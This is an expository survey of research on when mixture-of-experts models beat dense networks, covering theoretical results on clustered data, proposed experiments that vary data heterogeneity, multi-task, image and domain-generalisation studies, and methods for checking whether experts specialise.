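The two positive examples together contain the same six patches as the two negative ones, so their scores have the same sum. Classifying all four correctly would require the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, so the model must get at least one wrong. The misleading patch contradicts the label in half of all examples, so the error rate is at least ½ × ¼ = 1/8. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 87.5% for any choice of f or any width, provided the true and misleading label patches have the same distribution of strengths.

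Chen and colleagues tested this with four clusters and 16,000 training examples. The MoE models had eight experts of 16 filters each (a filter is one weight vector applied to every patch) and ran one expert per input. Nonlinear models cubed each filter's response. Dispatch entropy measures how mixed the clusters are within each expert, from 0 when every expert receives inputs from a single cluster to 1.39 when every expert receives inputs equally from all four.

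| Model | Filters stored | Filters run | Test accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, linear | 128 | 128 | 74.8% | – |
| Single, nonlinear | 128 | 128 | 72.7% | – |
| Single, nonlinear | 512 | 512 | 67.8% | – |
| MoE, linear experts | 128 | 16 | 95.9% | 1.16 |
| MoE, nonlinear experts | 128 | 16 | 99.99% | 0.01 |

The MoE models win here with the same number of stored filters, so extra storage can't explain the result. The single network has a special handicap, however, because it never combines information from two patches. The MoE model does, since its router adds up scores from all the patches before it picks an expert. A dense network that first adds the patches into one vector s could do the same with ReLU units. For each cluster it would compute

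$$\text{relu}(m\,u_k \cdot s + v_k \cdot s) - \text{relu}(m\,u_k \cdot s - v_k \cdot s) - v_k \cdot s$$

With a large enough m and no noise, this equals the label signal in cluster k and zero in every other cluster. A transformer mixes tokens through attention before each feed-forward block, so the 87.5% limit doesn't apply to dense transformer language models.

### How the experts and the router divide the work

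The linear experts did worse than the nonlinear ones even though they could represent a perfect answer, with expert k reading v_k and the router reading u_k. The difference arises in training. When a filter's response is cubed, its push towards a label direction grows with the square of its current alignment with that direction. A filter that starts out twice as close to v₁ as to v₂ is pushed four times as hard towards v₁, so small random differences at the start turn into specialisation. A linear filter gets the same push whatever its alignment, so every linear expert learns all the label directions and the router gains little by preferring one expert. A linear model that weights all label directions equally is right whenever the misleading patch agrees with the label or is the weaker of the two, which happens 75% of the time. The single linear network scored almost exactly that. Adding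 a load-balancing loss to the linear MoE model left its accuracy at 95.1%, since an even load doesn't make the experts different.

For the cubic experts, Chen and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the clusters in stages:

1. The router's weights start at zero and training adds random noise to its scores, so every expert sees examples from every cluster.
2. During this exploration, each expert becomes accurate on the cluster whose label direction was closest to one of its initial filters.
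3. Examples with the centre patch u_k now have a lower loss when they go to an expert that is good at cluster k, so the router's gradient raises that expert's score along u_k.

The training rule also rescales each expert's gradient to the same length, so experts that receive few examples learn as fast as the others. The proof needs somewhat more experts than clusters, so that every cluster is likely to get at least one. In one run with eight experts, four each handled a whole cluster and the other four received no examples. A language model's load-balancing loss would discourage that outcome.

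Text meets some of these assumptions. Almost every sentence of natural language or code contains signs of which language it is in, much like a centre patch. Topics and styles within English overlap far more, and real sources are rarely equally common. In a small test, Chen and colleagues classified the sentiment of English, French and Russian posts and reviews from frozen sentence embeddings, which are vectors produced by a pretrained model. The MoE model reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for a single classifier. Its router sent 80% of the English examples to one expert that received almost nothing else. It split French mainly between two experts and Russian between two, one of which also handled French. Each expert was as large as the single classifier, so part of the gain may come from having more parameters to store information.

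A test on images partly separates the two explanations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an MoE model with four experts did no better than a single network of the same design (95.3% against 95.5% for the largest design, ResNet18). When the task was changed to detecting whether a picture had been rotated, the MoE model reached 92.6% and the single network 88.2%. Two other network designs showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues argue that the rotation task has hidden clusters. In the trained MoE model's internal representation of rotated pictures, most frogs fell into one cluster and most ships into another. The MoE models had about four times as many parameters in both tasks, so extra parameters alone weren't enough to produce a gain on ordinary CIFAR-10. But the tasks also differ in number of classes and length of training, so the clusters may not be the only reason.

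### A signal that cancels between groups

A dense network may also fail to learn something it could represent, because the groups' gradients cancel. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, prove this for data close in spirit to y = c·x. In group c the target is

$$y = f_c(w_c \cdot x) + s_c \, g(w_g \cdot x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sum_c s_c = 0$$

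Each group has its own function f_c. All groups also share the function g, but each group multiplies it by a factor s_c, whose sign and size vary so that the shared term averages to zero over the groups. The input also contains a weak signal of which group it belongs to.

Whether a network finds a direction such as w_g depends on how its units start to align with it. In d dimensions, a random unit has an alignment of about 1/√d with any given direction, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. If the alignment is a, then early in training it grows at a rate proportional to

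$$a^{k^* - 1}$$

The information exponent k* is the order of the first nonzero term when the function is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials. When k* is high, random initial weights receive almost no signal about the right direction. In the dense network, the groups' contributions to the shared direction nearly cancel, which effectively raises the exponent for g by one. With d = 10,000, the weights initially grow towards the shared direction about a hundred times more slowly than towards the groups' own directions. The units align with the groups' directions first and never learn the shared direction w_g, even with unlimited data.

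The MoE model avoids this failure because its experts drift towards different groups early in training, through the same kind of chance differences as in the cubic experts. The router learns from those differences, and once each expert sees a single group, g no longer cancels and the expert can learn it. Kawata and colleagues prove that this takes about d^(k*−1) examples, but only for training in four separate stages, with the experts' weights reset halfway, whereas a language model's router and experts are trained together. Their simulation, with two groups in 200 dimensions, illustrates the MoE model's progress on functions of exponent 3, but the proof that the dense network fails needs an exponent of at least 5.

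Exact cancellation across a whole text corpus seems unlikely. The same word can have different likely continuations in different languages (*die* is an article in German and a verb in English), but languages also share a great deal, and *PiKE* measured little gradient conflict between them. The theorem gives a reason to look for cancellation in particular layers and features, but it doesn't predict how often cancellation occurs.

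### Noise from features that do not apply

Chen and colleagues' synthetic test is one of the few cases so far in which an MoE model beat a dense model of equal total size because of the data's structure, though that dense model was unusually restricted. Sun and colleagues look for such an advantage in a more general setting. As in their simple example with one feature per group, each input uses one group of features, and noise is added to every feature. Without the noise, a table with inputs as rows and features as columns would split into diagonal blocks. Each expert is smaller than the dense model, and together the experts have the same number of weights as it does.

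The simplified case of this result had equally common groups. With one feature per group, let p_i be the share of inputs from group i, λ_i the variance of its feature, β_i its true weight and σ² the variance of the noise. The lowest possible errors are

$$R_{\text{dense}} = \sum_i \frac{p_i \, \sigma^2 \lambda_i \beta_i^2}{p_i \lambda_i + \sigma^2}, \qquad R_{\text{MoE}} = \sum_i \frac{p_i \, \sigma^2 \lambda_i \beta_i^2}{\lambda_i + \sigma^2}$$

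With several features per group, covariance matrices replace λ_i. The two formulas differ only by the p_i in the first denominator. In a dense linear model, a weight on group i's feature helps on the fraction p_i of inputs that belong to that group but adds noise on all inputs, so the best fit shrinks the weight.

The shrinking increases error most on rare groups. Suppose one group supplies 90% of the inputs and another 10%, with λ and β equal to 1 and σ² = 0.25. The dense model shrinks the rare group's weight from 1 to 0.29. Its error is 0.22 on the common group and 0.68 on the rare one, while the MoE model's error is 0.20 on both. If this mechanism operates in language models, the MoE model's advantage should be mainly on the minority sources in a training mix.

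The formula holds only if routing is perfect, and in the smallest cases it is far from perfect. Suppose there are two equally common groups with one feature each and the same noise as before. The best router picks the group whose reading has the larger absolute value, but noise makes it pick the wrong group for 27% of inputs. This raises the MoE error from 0.20 to about 0.31, close to the dense error of 0.33. Groups with many features are easier to recognise, and Sun and colleagues prove that a near-perfect router is possible with enough data. However, their router uses squares of the features, while the usual MoE router is linear. They also show that a dense model can do better than an MoE when a disturbance is strong enough to send inputs to the wrong expert.

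The dense model in the formula is also linear. A ReLU unit with a threshold can filter out small noisy readings, so a nonlinear dense network may recover part of the loss. In tests on synthetic data, two-layer ReLU MoE networks were still more robust to noise than their dense counterparts.

To see whether language models contain such blocks, Sun and colleagues examined the inputs to feed-forward layers in Llama-2-7B. They set the weakest activations to zero, clustered the features into 20 groups and assigned each token to the group it activated most. Diagonal blocks appeared after they sorted features and tokens by group, more clearly in early layers and when they zeroed more activations. Such sorting would produce some diagonal pattern even in random numbers, so a comparison with shuffled data would strengthen the evidence.

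They also trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, on the internal activations of T5-small, an older Google language model whose weights stayed fixed. The MoE version had a separate probe for each cluster of features and a router trained to pick the best probe. At test time they added strong random noise to the activations and recorded how many points each classifier lost:

| Task | Best dense probe | MoE probe |
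|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 10.25 | 7.67 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 9.31 | 7.98 |
| AG News (news topics) | 3.92 | 7.75 |

The MoE probes lost less than the dense probes on three tasks but about twice as much on news topics (AG News). News topics form the most obvious groups of the four tasks, so this exception fits the theory poorly. However, in a more detailed table in the same paper, at the same noise strength, the MoE probes also lost less on AG News, dropping 26 to 27 points against 32 for one kind of dense probe. The size and even the direction of the effect therefore seem to depend on the details of the test. The noise is also artificial, and interference inside a real network may not look like independent random numbers.

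Two tests used complete networks. Sun and colleagues trained small dense and MoE language models from scratch with equal total feed-forward parameters, though the MoE model used only about 60% of them per token. The MoE model reached a lower validation loss with fewer training examples. In Wael's TinyStories runs, the dense model matched on total parameters did better than the MoE model, so the result may depend on the corpus or the training length. Sun and colleagues used a more varied corpus, but they didn't train on a uniform one for comparison.

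The second test compared an MoE image classifier with a dense one on pictures with added noise. They were almost equally accurate on clean pictures (84.8% for the MoE model and 84.3% for the dense one), but at the strongest noise level the MoE model scored 59.7% and the dense model 46.6%. The MoE model's input images had almost three times as many pixels (384 × 384 versus 224 × 224), which could account for much of its robustness.

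### Recovering the experts and predicting well

Even when the data come from separate groups, an MoE model can predict well without learning one expert per group, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*. They assume that k true experts generate the data. For each input, a router activates K of them and assigns each a probability. The observed value is the output of one active expert, chosen with those probabilities, plus Gaussian noise. The paper studies how accurately the best-fitting model recovers the individual experts from n examples.

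Let Δ be the separation, which is the average difference between the outputs of the two most similar experts. Leaving out constants, their upper bounds on the error in the recovered experts are

$$\text{all } k \text{ active: } \Delta^{-(2k-2)} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}, \qquad K \text{ active: } \Delta^{-(2K-2)} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

When all eight experts run, the exponent is 14, so halving the separation multiplies the bound by 16,384. When only two run, the exponent is 2 and the same change multiplies the bound by 4. When only one runs, the penalty disappears for the function the router selects, even if some experts are identical. The error in the model's estimated probabilities for the observed values shrinks at the rate √(log n / n) regardless of the separation.

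Similar experts are hard to tell apart because changes in their outputs and their mixing weights can offset each other. Suppose two experts are active and the noise has variance 1. In one model they return 0.1 and −0.1, each with probability 0.5. In another they return 0.2 with probability 0.2 and −0.05 with probability 0.8. Both mixtures have the same mean and variance, and their probability densities differ by less than 0.0002 everywhere, compared with a peak of about 0.4. A model could predict almost perfectly with either pair of experts, and you would need an enormous sample to tell which pair is correct.

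Distinct groups in the data make recovery easier. When the true experts form well-separated clusters, the exponent for a mixture that runs every expert depends on the size of the largest cluster. Eight experts in four distant pairs therefore have an exponent of 2 instead of 14. This result requires further conditions, including that the fitted experts already fall into the right clusters.

The smaller exponent for sparse routing does not show that sparse mixtures beat ordinary dense networks, because Nguyen and colleagues only compare mixtures that run few experts with mixtures that run all of them. The sparse bound covers each expert only on inputs where it is active, and only in regions that contain a reasonable share of the data. Which fitted expert matches which true expert can also change from region to region. All the results are upper bounds, and whether the exponents are the best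 possible is an open question.

Language models satisfy few of the assumptions behind these bounds. The proofs assume that the number of experts and the noise level are known, that inputs are spread evenly over a box, and that expert functions are smooth, which excludes general ReLU networks. They also concern the best possible fit, which training may not reach. An MoE layer also adds its active experts' outputs together instead of choosing one at random. If two experts always run together with equal weights, adding a vector to one expert's output and subtracting it from the other's leaves the layer's output unchanged. Training can therefore reach the same loss with many different divisions of work, so a low loss on mixed text isn't evidence that any expert corresponds to a task.

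## Varying the heterogeneity of the data on purpose

To test the heterogeneity claim directly, one can train dense and MoE models on data of low heterogeneity and, separately, on data of high heterogeneity, using the same rule to size the dense model both times. If the claim is right, the MoE model's gain over the dense model should be larger on the more heterogeneous data.

### Crossing the data with the architecture

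The smallest version needs four training runs. The losses here are invented for illustration, and the dense model matches the MoE model's active parameters:

| Data | Dense loss | MoE loss | MoE gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Mixed | 2.40 | 2.25 | 0.15 |

The important result is that the gain rises from 0.05 on uniform data to 0.15 on mixed data. Extra storage alone could produce the gain of 0.05. The higher losses in the second row show only that the mixed data are harder to predict. If the mixed data had just made every loss 20% higher, the gain would have risen only to 0.06, so the rise to 0.15 needs another explanation.

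That explanation could be interference or simply the greater storage that varied data call for. Repeating the comparison at equal total parameters helps to tell these apart. Here are two invented outcomes for the same MoE models:

| Outcome | Larger dense model, uniform | MoE gain | Larger dense model, mixed | MoE gain | Rise in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.92 | −0.03 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
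| B | 1.92 | −0.03 | 2.22 | −0.03 | 0 |

In outcome A, most of the rise remains when the MoE model is compared with a dense model that stores as much, which supports the heterogeneity claim. In outcome B, enlarging the dense model removes the whole rise, as the storage explanation predicts. A developer might choose the MoE model in either case, but only outcome A is evidence that it handles mixed data in a way a dense model of the same size can't.

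The uniform condition needs a separate run for every source in the mix. Let source k make up a share w_k of the mixture, and let G_k be the MoE gain when both models train on that source alone. The quantity to report is

$$G_{\text{mix}} - \sum_k w_k \, G_k$$

Suppose the mix is half encyclopaedia articles and half code, and the uniform row above came from the encyclopaedia alone. If code alone would have given a gain of 0.25, the average over the two sources is 0.15, the same as the gain on the mix. Mixing would then have added nothing, and the gain on the mix would be larger than on the encyclopaedia only because MoE models do well on code.

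The amount of text is harder to control. Compared with training on one source alone, a two-way mix halves the tokens from each source if the total stays fixed, and doubles the length of the run if the tokens per source stay fixed. Either choice can change the MoE model's gain over the dense one even if heterogeneity has no effect, because small MoE models in *Slicing and Dicing* did worse than dense ones in short runs and better in long ones. Running both versions shows how much the choice matters.

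The rise is also noisier than a single loss because it combines four of them. If each loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 across random seeds, the rise has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and averaging over four seeds reduces that to about 0.02. Training three models (the MoE model and both dense baselines) on each of the two sources and on their mixture, with four seeds each, takes 36 runs.

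### Tasks with a controlled relationship

With synthetic data, an experimenter can set the heterogeneity exactly. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts*, did this for models that learn two tasks at once, as a recommendation system does when it predicts both whether someone will watch a film and whether they will like it. Each synthetic task had its own weight vector. With u₁ and u₂ as perpendicular vectors of length 1, c as a constant and p as a number between −1 and 1, the two vectors were

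$$w_1 = c\,u_1, \qquad w_2 = c\left(p\,u_1 + \sqrt{1-p^2}\;u_2\right)$$

The target for each task was w·x, plus a sum of sine waves of w·x, plus a little noise, where w is the task's weight vector. Ma and colleagues define the task correlation, p, as the cosine of the angle between the two tasks' weight vectors. At p = 1, the tasks are the same function with separate noise. At p = 0.5, the vectors are 60° apart.

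They first trained a dense network with a shared layer of 16 units and a small separate network on top for each task. Its loss, averaged over 200 runs, rose as p fell. The inputs, the number of tasks and the training settings stayed the same, so the change in the relationship between the tasks caused the increase.

Their MoE model replaced the shared layer with several experts and gave each task its own router, or gate:

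$$f^k(x) = \sum_{i} g^k_i(x)\, f_i(x), \qquad g^k(x) = \text{softmax}(W^k x)$$

Here f_i is an expert and g^k holds task k's weights on the experts. Both tasks read the same input x, so a single router that sees only x would give them the same blend of experts, while separate gates let them use different blends. Ma and colleagues compared this multi-gate model with a one-gate version and with the shared dense network at p = 0.5, p = 0.9 and p = 1, and it did better than both, especially at low correlation.

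Idle parameters can't explain that pattern, because every expert runs on every input and the gates add a negligible number of parameters. Capacity might explain part of it, because the 16 shared units need to represent one function at p = 1 and two at lower p. If the dense network was short of units, a wider shared layer would help at low correlation.

The gain can also depend on whether training finds the right division of the data. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) compares a monolithic model, which has no separate modules, with three kinds of modular model on synthetic data that follow a varying number of rules. The first modular model learns from the data how to choose a module, the second is told which information should drive the choice, and the third has the correct assignment built in. The correct assignment helped most when there were many rules, as the heterogeneity claim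 predicts. But the first modular model, trained end to end, often beat the monolithic one by only a small margin. As the number of rules grew, it became more likely to collapse onto a few modules and worse at matching modules to rules.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on simple sentences in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*. Each task is a table of facts, such as which country a landmark is in, plus several sentence templates that express them. They prove that a one-layer MoE transformer can give each task its own expert. If a task has T templates of at most L words each and fewer than N facts, its expert needs at most LT + N neurons, or roughly 250 for five ten-word templates and about 200 facts. A dense transformer can solve the same tasks with no more neurons in total than the MoE, so here too experts save computation but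 not storage.

For the experiments, they took facts from the WikiData5M database, with five templates and 200 pairs of names per task. They trained one-layer transformers on 10 to 40 tasks with one to nine experts, running one expert per token. The model with one expert is in effect a dense model with the same active size. Accuracy is the share of generated sentences that exactly match a sentence in the dataset, averaged over three runs. The last three columns give the change, in percentage points, from using nine experts instead of one:

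| Tasks | Accuracy with one expert | Nine experts, ordinary training | With load-balancing loss | With each task assigned to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.8% | −0.1 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| 20 | 87.6% | −0.7 | −0.1 | +3.1 |
| 30 | 86.3% | +2.5 | +3.2 | +4.5 |
| 40 | 88.8% | +2.1 | +2.1 | +3.6 |

The gains are larger at 30 and 40 tasks than at 10 and 20, as the heterogeneity claim predicts, but the evidence is weak. At 10 tasks, going from five experts to seven lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 87.5%, so changes of two points can happen without any trend. The nine-expert model also stores nine times as many expert weights, and the comparison included no dense model of that total size. Each expert has only about 600 weights. The word tables must hold far more, since every quoted name is a single token with its own entry.

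Each task added its own sentences to the training data, and every model made 50 passes over it, so the models with 40 tasks trained for about four times as many steps as those with 10. The extra training may be why the one-expert model was as accurate on 40 tasks as on 10, although interference should have made it worse.

For the last column, Nandakumar and colleagues assigned each task to an expert and added a loss that penalised the router for sending the task's tokens elsewhere. With 20 tasks and seven experts, the ordinary and load-balanced models spread each task over several experts, while with the added loss most of each task went to a single expert. This cleaner division changed accuracy by −0.4 to +3.8 points, with an average of about one point over the 16 settings with more than one expert. The benefit did not grow steadily with the number of tasks.

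### Up to 160 control tasks

*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of tasks over a much wider range. Its models learn to control simulated robots from recordings. A Decision Transformer treats a recording as a sequence of states, actions and rewards and learns to predict the next action. The dense baseline, Prompt-DT, also receives a short sample recording that shows which task to perform.

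The full set has 160 tasks. Fifty ask a robot arm to handle different objects, and 30 involve simulated bodies with different shapes and goals. Another 40 ask a simulated cheetah to run at a given speed, and the last 40 ask a four-legged "ant" to move in a given direction. Smaller sets kept these proportions. Kong and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of the 160 tasks to measure its difficulty, then chose sets with about the same average difficulty. A larger set was therefore more crowded without being harder task by task. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

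| Tasks | Dense model, 173 million parameters | MoE model | MoE parameters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.17 | 89.23 | 48 million | 1.06 |
| 80 | 75.70 | 80.66 | 98 million | 4.96 |
| 160 | 71.65 | 78.21 | 174 million | 6.56 |

The gain rose by 5.5 points between 10 and 160 tasks. The MoE model runs all its experts on every input, so at 160 tasks the two models match in both total and active parameters. With fewer tasks, the dense model was larger. A lack of capacity doesn't seem to have held the dense model back either, since Kong and colleagues trained dense models of several sizes on each set and found no meaningful improvement beyond 20 million parameters. These results look like outcome A in the invented example.

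The gain came almost entirely from the varied tasks. In the 160-task run, the MoE model led by 12.8 points on the arm and mixed-body tasks (65.90 against 53.07) and by 0.4 points on the cheetah and ant tasks (90.53 against 90.11). The cheetah tasks differ only in target speed and the ant tasks only in direction, so there may be little for separate experts to learn. But both models scored about 90 on these tasks, which leaves less room for a gain on a scale that stops at 100.

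How they trained the MoE model mattered more than its architecture. They first trained a small dense model on all the tasks and stopped when the conflict between task gradients peaked. Then they froze it, divided the tasks into groups and trained one expert on each group. Finally they froze the experts and trained only the router, which has to weight the experts without a task label. When they trained the same kind of MoE model from scratch in the ordinary way on 160 tasks, it scored 71.90, almost the same as the dense model's 71.65, and the gradients conflicted more inside its experts than in the dense model's feed-forward layers. Training all the experts together on top of the frozen model gave only 67.34.

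The tasks in a group didn't have to be similar for the experts to help. At 160 tasks, random groups scored 76.74, which is 5.1 points above the dense model, and grouping tasks by gradient similarity added another 1.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving each expert fewer tasks, whereas the usual explanation is that a router learns which inputs belong together.

The MoE model also used more compute. Kong and colleagues report a training time of 24.2 hours, compared with about 21.3 for the large dense model, but they count the expert stage as 1.8 hours because the experts can train in parallel. Training all 40 experts takes 72 GPU hours, which brings the whole procedure to about 94. The dense model was improving slowly late in training, so it might not have caught up even with four times the compute, but a comparison at equal compute would settle this.

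We can infer little about sparse models from this result. When Kong and colleagues ran only the four highest-scoring experts on each input, performance fell as they added experts to the model. They attribute this to uneven loads and unstable router training.

### Image models and unseen domains

Image generators now often have to do jobs that seem to conflict, such as changing one object in a photograph while preserving the rest, and placing a person in a new scene, which requires inventing most of the picture. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG-MoE*, trained one model to do both, using more than 11 million examples. In the last ten blocks of an existing image model, they replaced the feed-forward network that processes image tokens with four experts of the same size, one of which runs on each token.

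They also trained the router to reflect the task. Another AI model tagged every training example with the scope of the edit, its type and what had to stay unchanged. A small network then tried to predict an embedding of those tags, s, from how the example's tokens had scored the experts. With ŝ for the prediction, the extra loss was 1 − cos(ŝ, s), which is small only if examples with different tags use the experts differently. These scores measure how well the output preserves a subject, a face or a style from a reference image, with higher scores better:

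| Model | Subject | Face | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active parameters | 0.7196 | 0.3544 | 0.5177 |
| MoE, ordinary routing | 0.7355 | 0.3779 | 0.5251 |
| MoE, routing trained on task tags | 0.7620 | 0.4642 | 0.5679 |

Adding the tags improved all three scores more than switching from dense to ordinary MoE did. Both MoE models have the same experts, so extra weights can't explain the effect of the tags. Extra weights could explain the gain from dense to ordinary MoE, because the MoE layers have four times as many feed-forward weights as the dense layers, and Xu and colleagues didn't compare them with a dense model of equal total size. Three further scores in the same comparison are unreliable, because those for the dense model and the full MoE model are identical to the scores that the main results table gives for two other companies' systems.

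The larger gap is that the mix of tasks never changed. Xu and colleagues attribute the dense model's weakness to interference between tasks, but they didn't train a pair of models on a single task to test whether the gain shrinks there. That test matters because an MoE model can also beat a dense one on a single task. In *IntBMoE*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on ImageNet alone. A standard MoE model that runs one expert per token reached 70.0% accuracy and the dense model 66.4%. Each had about 3.95 million active parameters, though the MoE model stored 24 million in total. ImageNet is one labelled task, but it has a thousand classes of picture, so it isn't strictly uniform.

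The same study shows why it's hard to test the claim by comparing gains across datasets. The standard MoE model lowered the loss on MiniPile, a text collection, from 2.81 to 2.72, and raised the share of correctly predicted destinations on a travel dataset from 67.5% to 68.0%. These gains are on different scales, and the datasets differ in far more than heterogeneity, so ranking the gains would mean little.

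A cleaner design comes from domain generalisation, where a model trains on several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and is then tested on one it hasn't seen. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) raised the number of training domains from 3 to 17 but kept the total number of examples fixed, so variety increased without more data. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each domain combined a rotation angle with a strength of correlation between the digits' colour and the label. In the test domain, the digits were upright and their colour was uninformative.

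Their MoE model, MESSI, encourages each expert to represent a class in the same way across the domains that the expert serves. They compared it with CORAL, an older method that pushes features to match across all training domains. These are the accuracies, with CORAL at its weakest penalty, which gave its best peak:

| Domains | CORAL | MESSI | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 0.0 |
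| 5 | 50.8% | 57.1% | 6.4 |
| 7 | 68.5% | 74.0% | 5.6 |
| 9 | 72.0% | 75.3% | 3.4 |
| 13 | 71.0% | 74.1% | 3.1 |
| 17 | 69.4% | 73.5% | 4.1 |

MESSI's lead doesn't grow steadily as the data becomes more varied. It had little room to grow, because the digit labels are deliberately wrong 25% of the time, so even a model that recognised every digit would average only 75%. MESSI had already reached that limit with nine domains. The comparison also includes no plain dense model, so it can't separate the effect of having experts from the effect of aligning fewer domains.

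A separate test on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, partly isolates the effect of the experts. A dense model reached 86.2%, an MoE model with no alignment reached 89.1%, and the full method reached 90.9%. Forcing an MoE model to align all domains lowered its score to 87.1%. Another MoE design, DynMoE, scored 85.2%, below the dense model, so whether MoE helps depends on the design. More domains also did not bring larger gains across benchmarks. GMoE, another MoE design, beat the dense model by 1.1 points on PACS, which has four domains, but by only 0.5 on DomainNet, which has six.

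### Several languages

Multilingual data seem well suited to the crossed test, since an experimenter can add languages one at a time, but most of the existing evidence concerns other questions. Kudugunta and colleagues (2021) routed whole inputs to experts by task label in multilingual translation to make inference more efficient. Nandakumar and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such routing places knowledge about a domain in its own sub-network. The sentiment test by Chen and colleagues on English, French and Russian had no single-language condition, and *PiKE* compared gradients between languages only in dense models.

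Sharing can also help more in translation than in most mixtures. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which language pairs with little training data improved when a model learned them alongside pairs with plenty. An MoE model that gave each language its own experts might lose that benefit. The crossed test should report the gain for each language separately, because gains on languages with more data could hide worse results on those with less. Comparing losses between languages would also be misleading, since tokenisers split some languages into many more pieces than others.

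### When the router knows the task

In several of these experiments, the MoE model learned from information about the tasks that an ordinary router lacks. That information made a large difference to the gain over the dense model:

| Experiment | Gain, ordinary training | Gain, training with task information |
|---|---|---|
| Nandakumar and colleagues, 40 tasks, nine experts | 2.1 points | 3.6 points |
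| Kong and colleagues, 160 tasks, 40 experts | 0.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Xu and colleagues, face score | 0.024 | 0.110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a good division of the data could help, much like the correct assignment in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, but it isn't evidence of what a language model's router would do on unlabelled text. The gains in the left-hand column, which is closer to ordinary practice, are small. Token routing came much closer to label routing in *Uni-Perceiver-MoE*, where images and text are probably easier for a router to tell apart than two robot-arm tasks.

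A fair test of the right-hand column would give the dense model the same information. Xu and colleagues could have trained their dense model to predict the task tags from its hidden states, which might have improved it too. Kong and colleagues did include a baseline of this kind, HarmoDT, a dense model that learns a mask for each task to switch off the weights that conflict most with it. At 160 tasks and 173 million parameters, HarmoDT scored 72.80, compared with 71.65 for the plain dense model and 78.21 for the MoE model. On the more varied half of the tasks, the masks added 3.7 points and the experts added 12.8. The masks thus recovered less than a third of the experts' gain, although HarmoDT took 95.6 hours to train on a larger GPU.

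In Şuteu and Şerban's vision experiments, by contrast, a dense network with task-specific gates was competitive with MoE models. Whether masks or gates are enough may depend on how many tasks share the network. Şuteu and Şerban had at most five, while Kong and colleagues had 160. A test on mixed text can keep the comparison fair by giving source labels to both models or to neither.

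## Checking whether experts specialise and whether that pays

A language model's router normally has no task labels, so an evaluator has to find out after training whether its experts specialise. An expert specialises if the router uses it for a particular kind of input and the model depends on it for that input. The easiest check is to count which experts each kind of text uses. Probing examines what the neurons inside an expert respond to. Removing experts tests whether the model depends on them, and running the model on a few of its experts tests whether specialisation has a practical use.

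### Counting where the tokens go

An evaluator runs texts from several domains through the model and records which experts the router picks for each token. An expert that receives 10% of the code tokens specialises in code only if it receives a clearly smaller share of the tokens from other domains. To compare two domains, researchers often list the most-used experts in each and compute the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or about 0.78.

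Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that nearly the same experts ranked highest in every subject domain. They sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, three open MoE models with 64 or 128 experts per layer. The average similarity between domains was about 0.87 in all three. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight across all the domains. Words such as "the" and "which" were repeatedly routed to committee members, while technical terms were spread over many experts.

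They recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and exam questions often end in the same few words whatever their subject. In the layer with the 70.5% figure, four of 64 experts each took about 18% of the weight, eleven times an even share. Load-balancing losses are meant to prevent such concentration over a whole corpus, so routing at the last token is probably unusual. The committee's membership also depends on how many experts the model runs, which is normally eight for OLMoE. When Wang, Xu and colleagues ran six instead, only 39% of the members stayed in the committee, and with 12 or 16 under 30% did.

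Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing by the similarity of hidden states. Their first proposition limits how far apart the router's logits can be for two tokens with hidden states h_i and h_j:

$$\|P h_i - P h_j\| \le \|P\,\Pi\| \; \|\Pi (h_i - h_j)\| + \|P (I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j)\|$$

P is the router matrix, I is the identity matrix, and Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the hidden states. The norm of a vector is its length, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the hidden states vary mainly along those directions, the last term is small and similar hidden states must get similar logits.

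The four-expert router from the first worked example has rows (0, 1), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −1). With only two dimensions, Π can keep both, so the last term disappears. This router stretches a vector by at most 1.77, so if a token's hidden state is within 0.1 of (1, 2), its logits are within 0.18 of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1. That change is too small to alter the top two, so the token must go to experts 1 and 3. But tokens sent to the same experts can have very different hidden states. The hidden state (2, 4) is far from (1, 2), but its logits are exactly twice as large, so it goes to the same two experts. In five pretrained models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar logits, while tokens with different hidden states only sometimes did.

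On this account, a standing committee reflects something all the texts share, such as grammar. But a web page and a mathematical page had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection, and they shared fewer experts.

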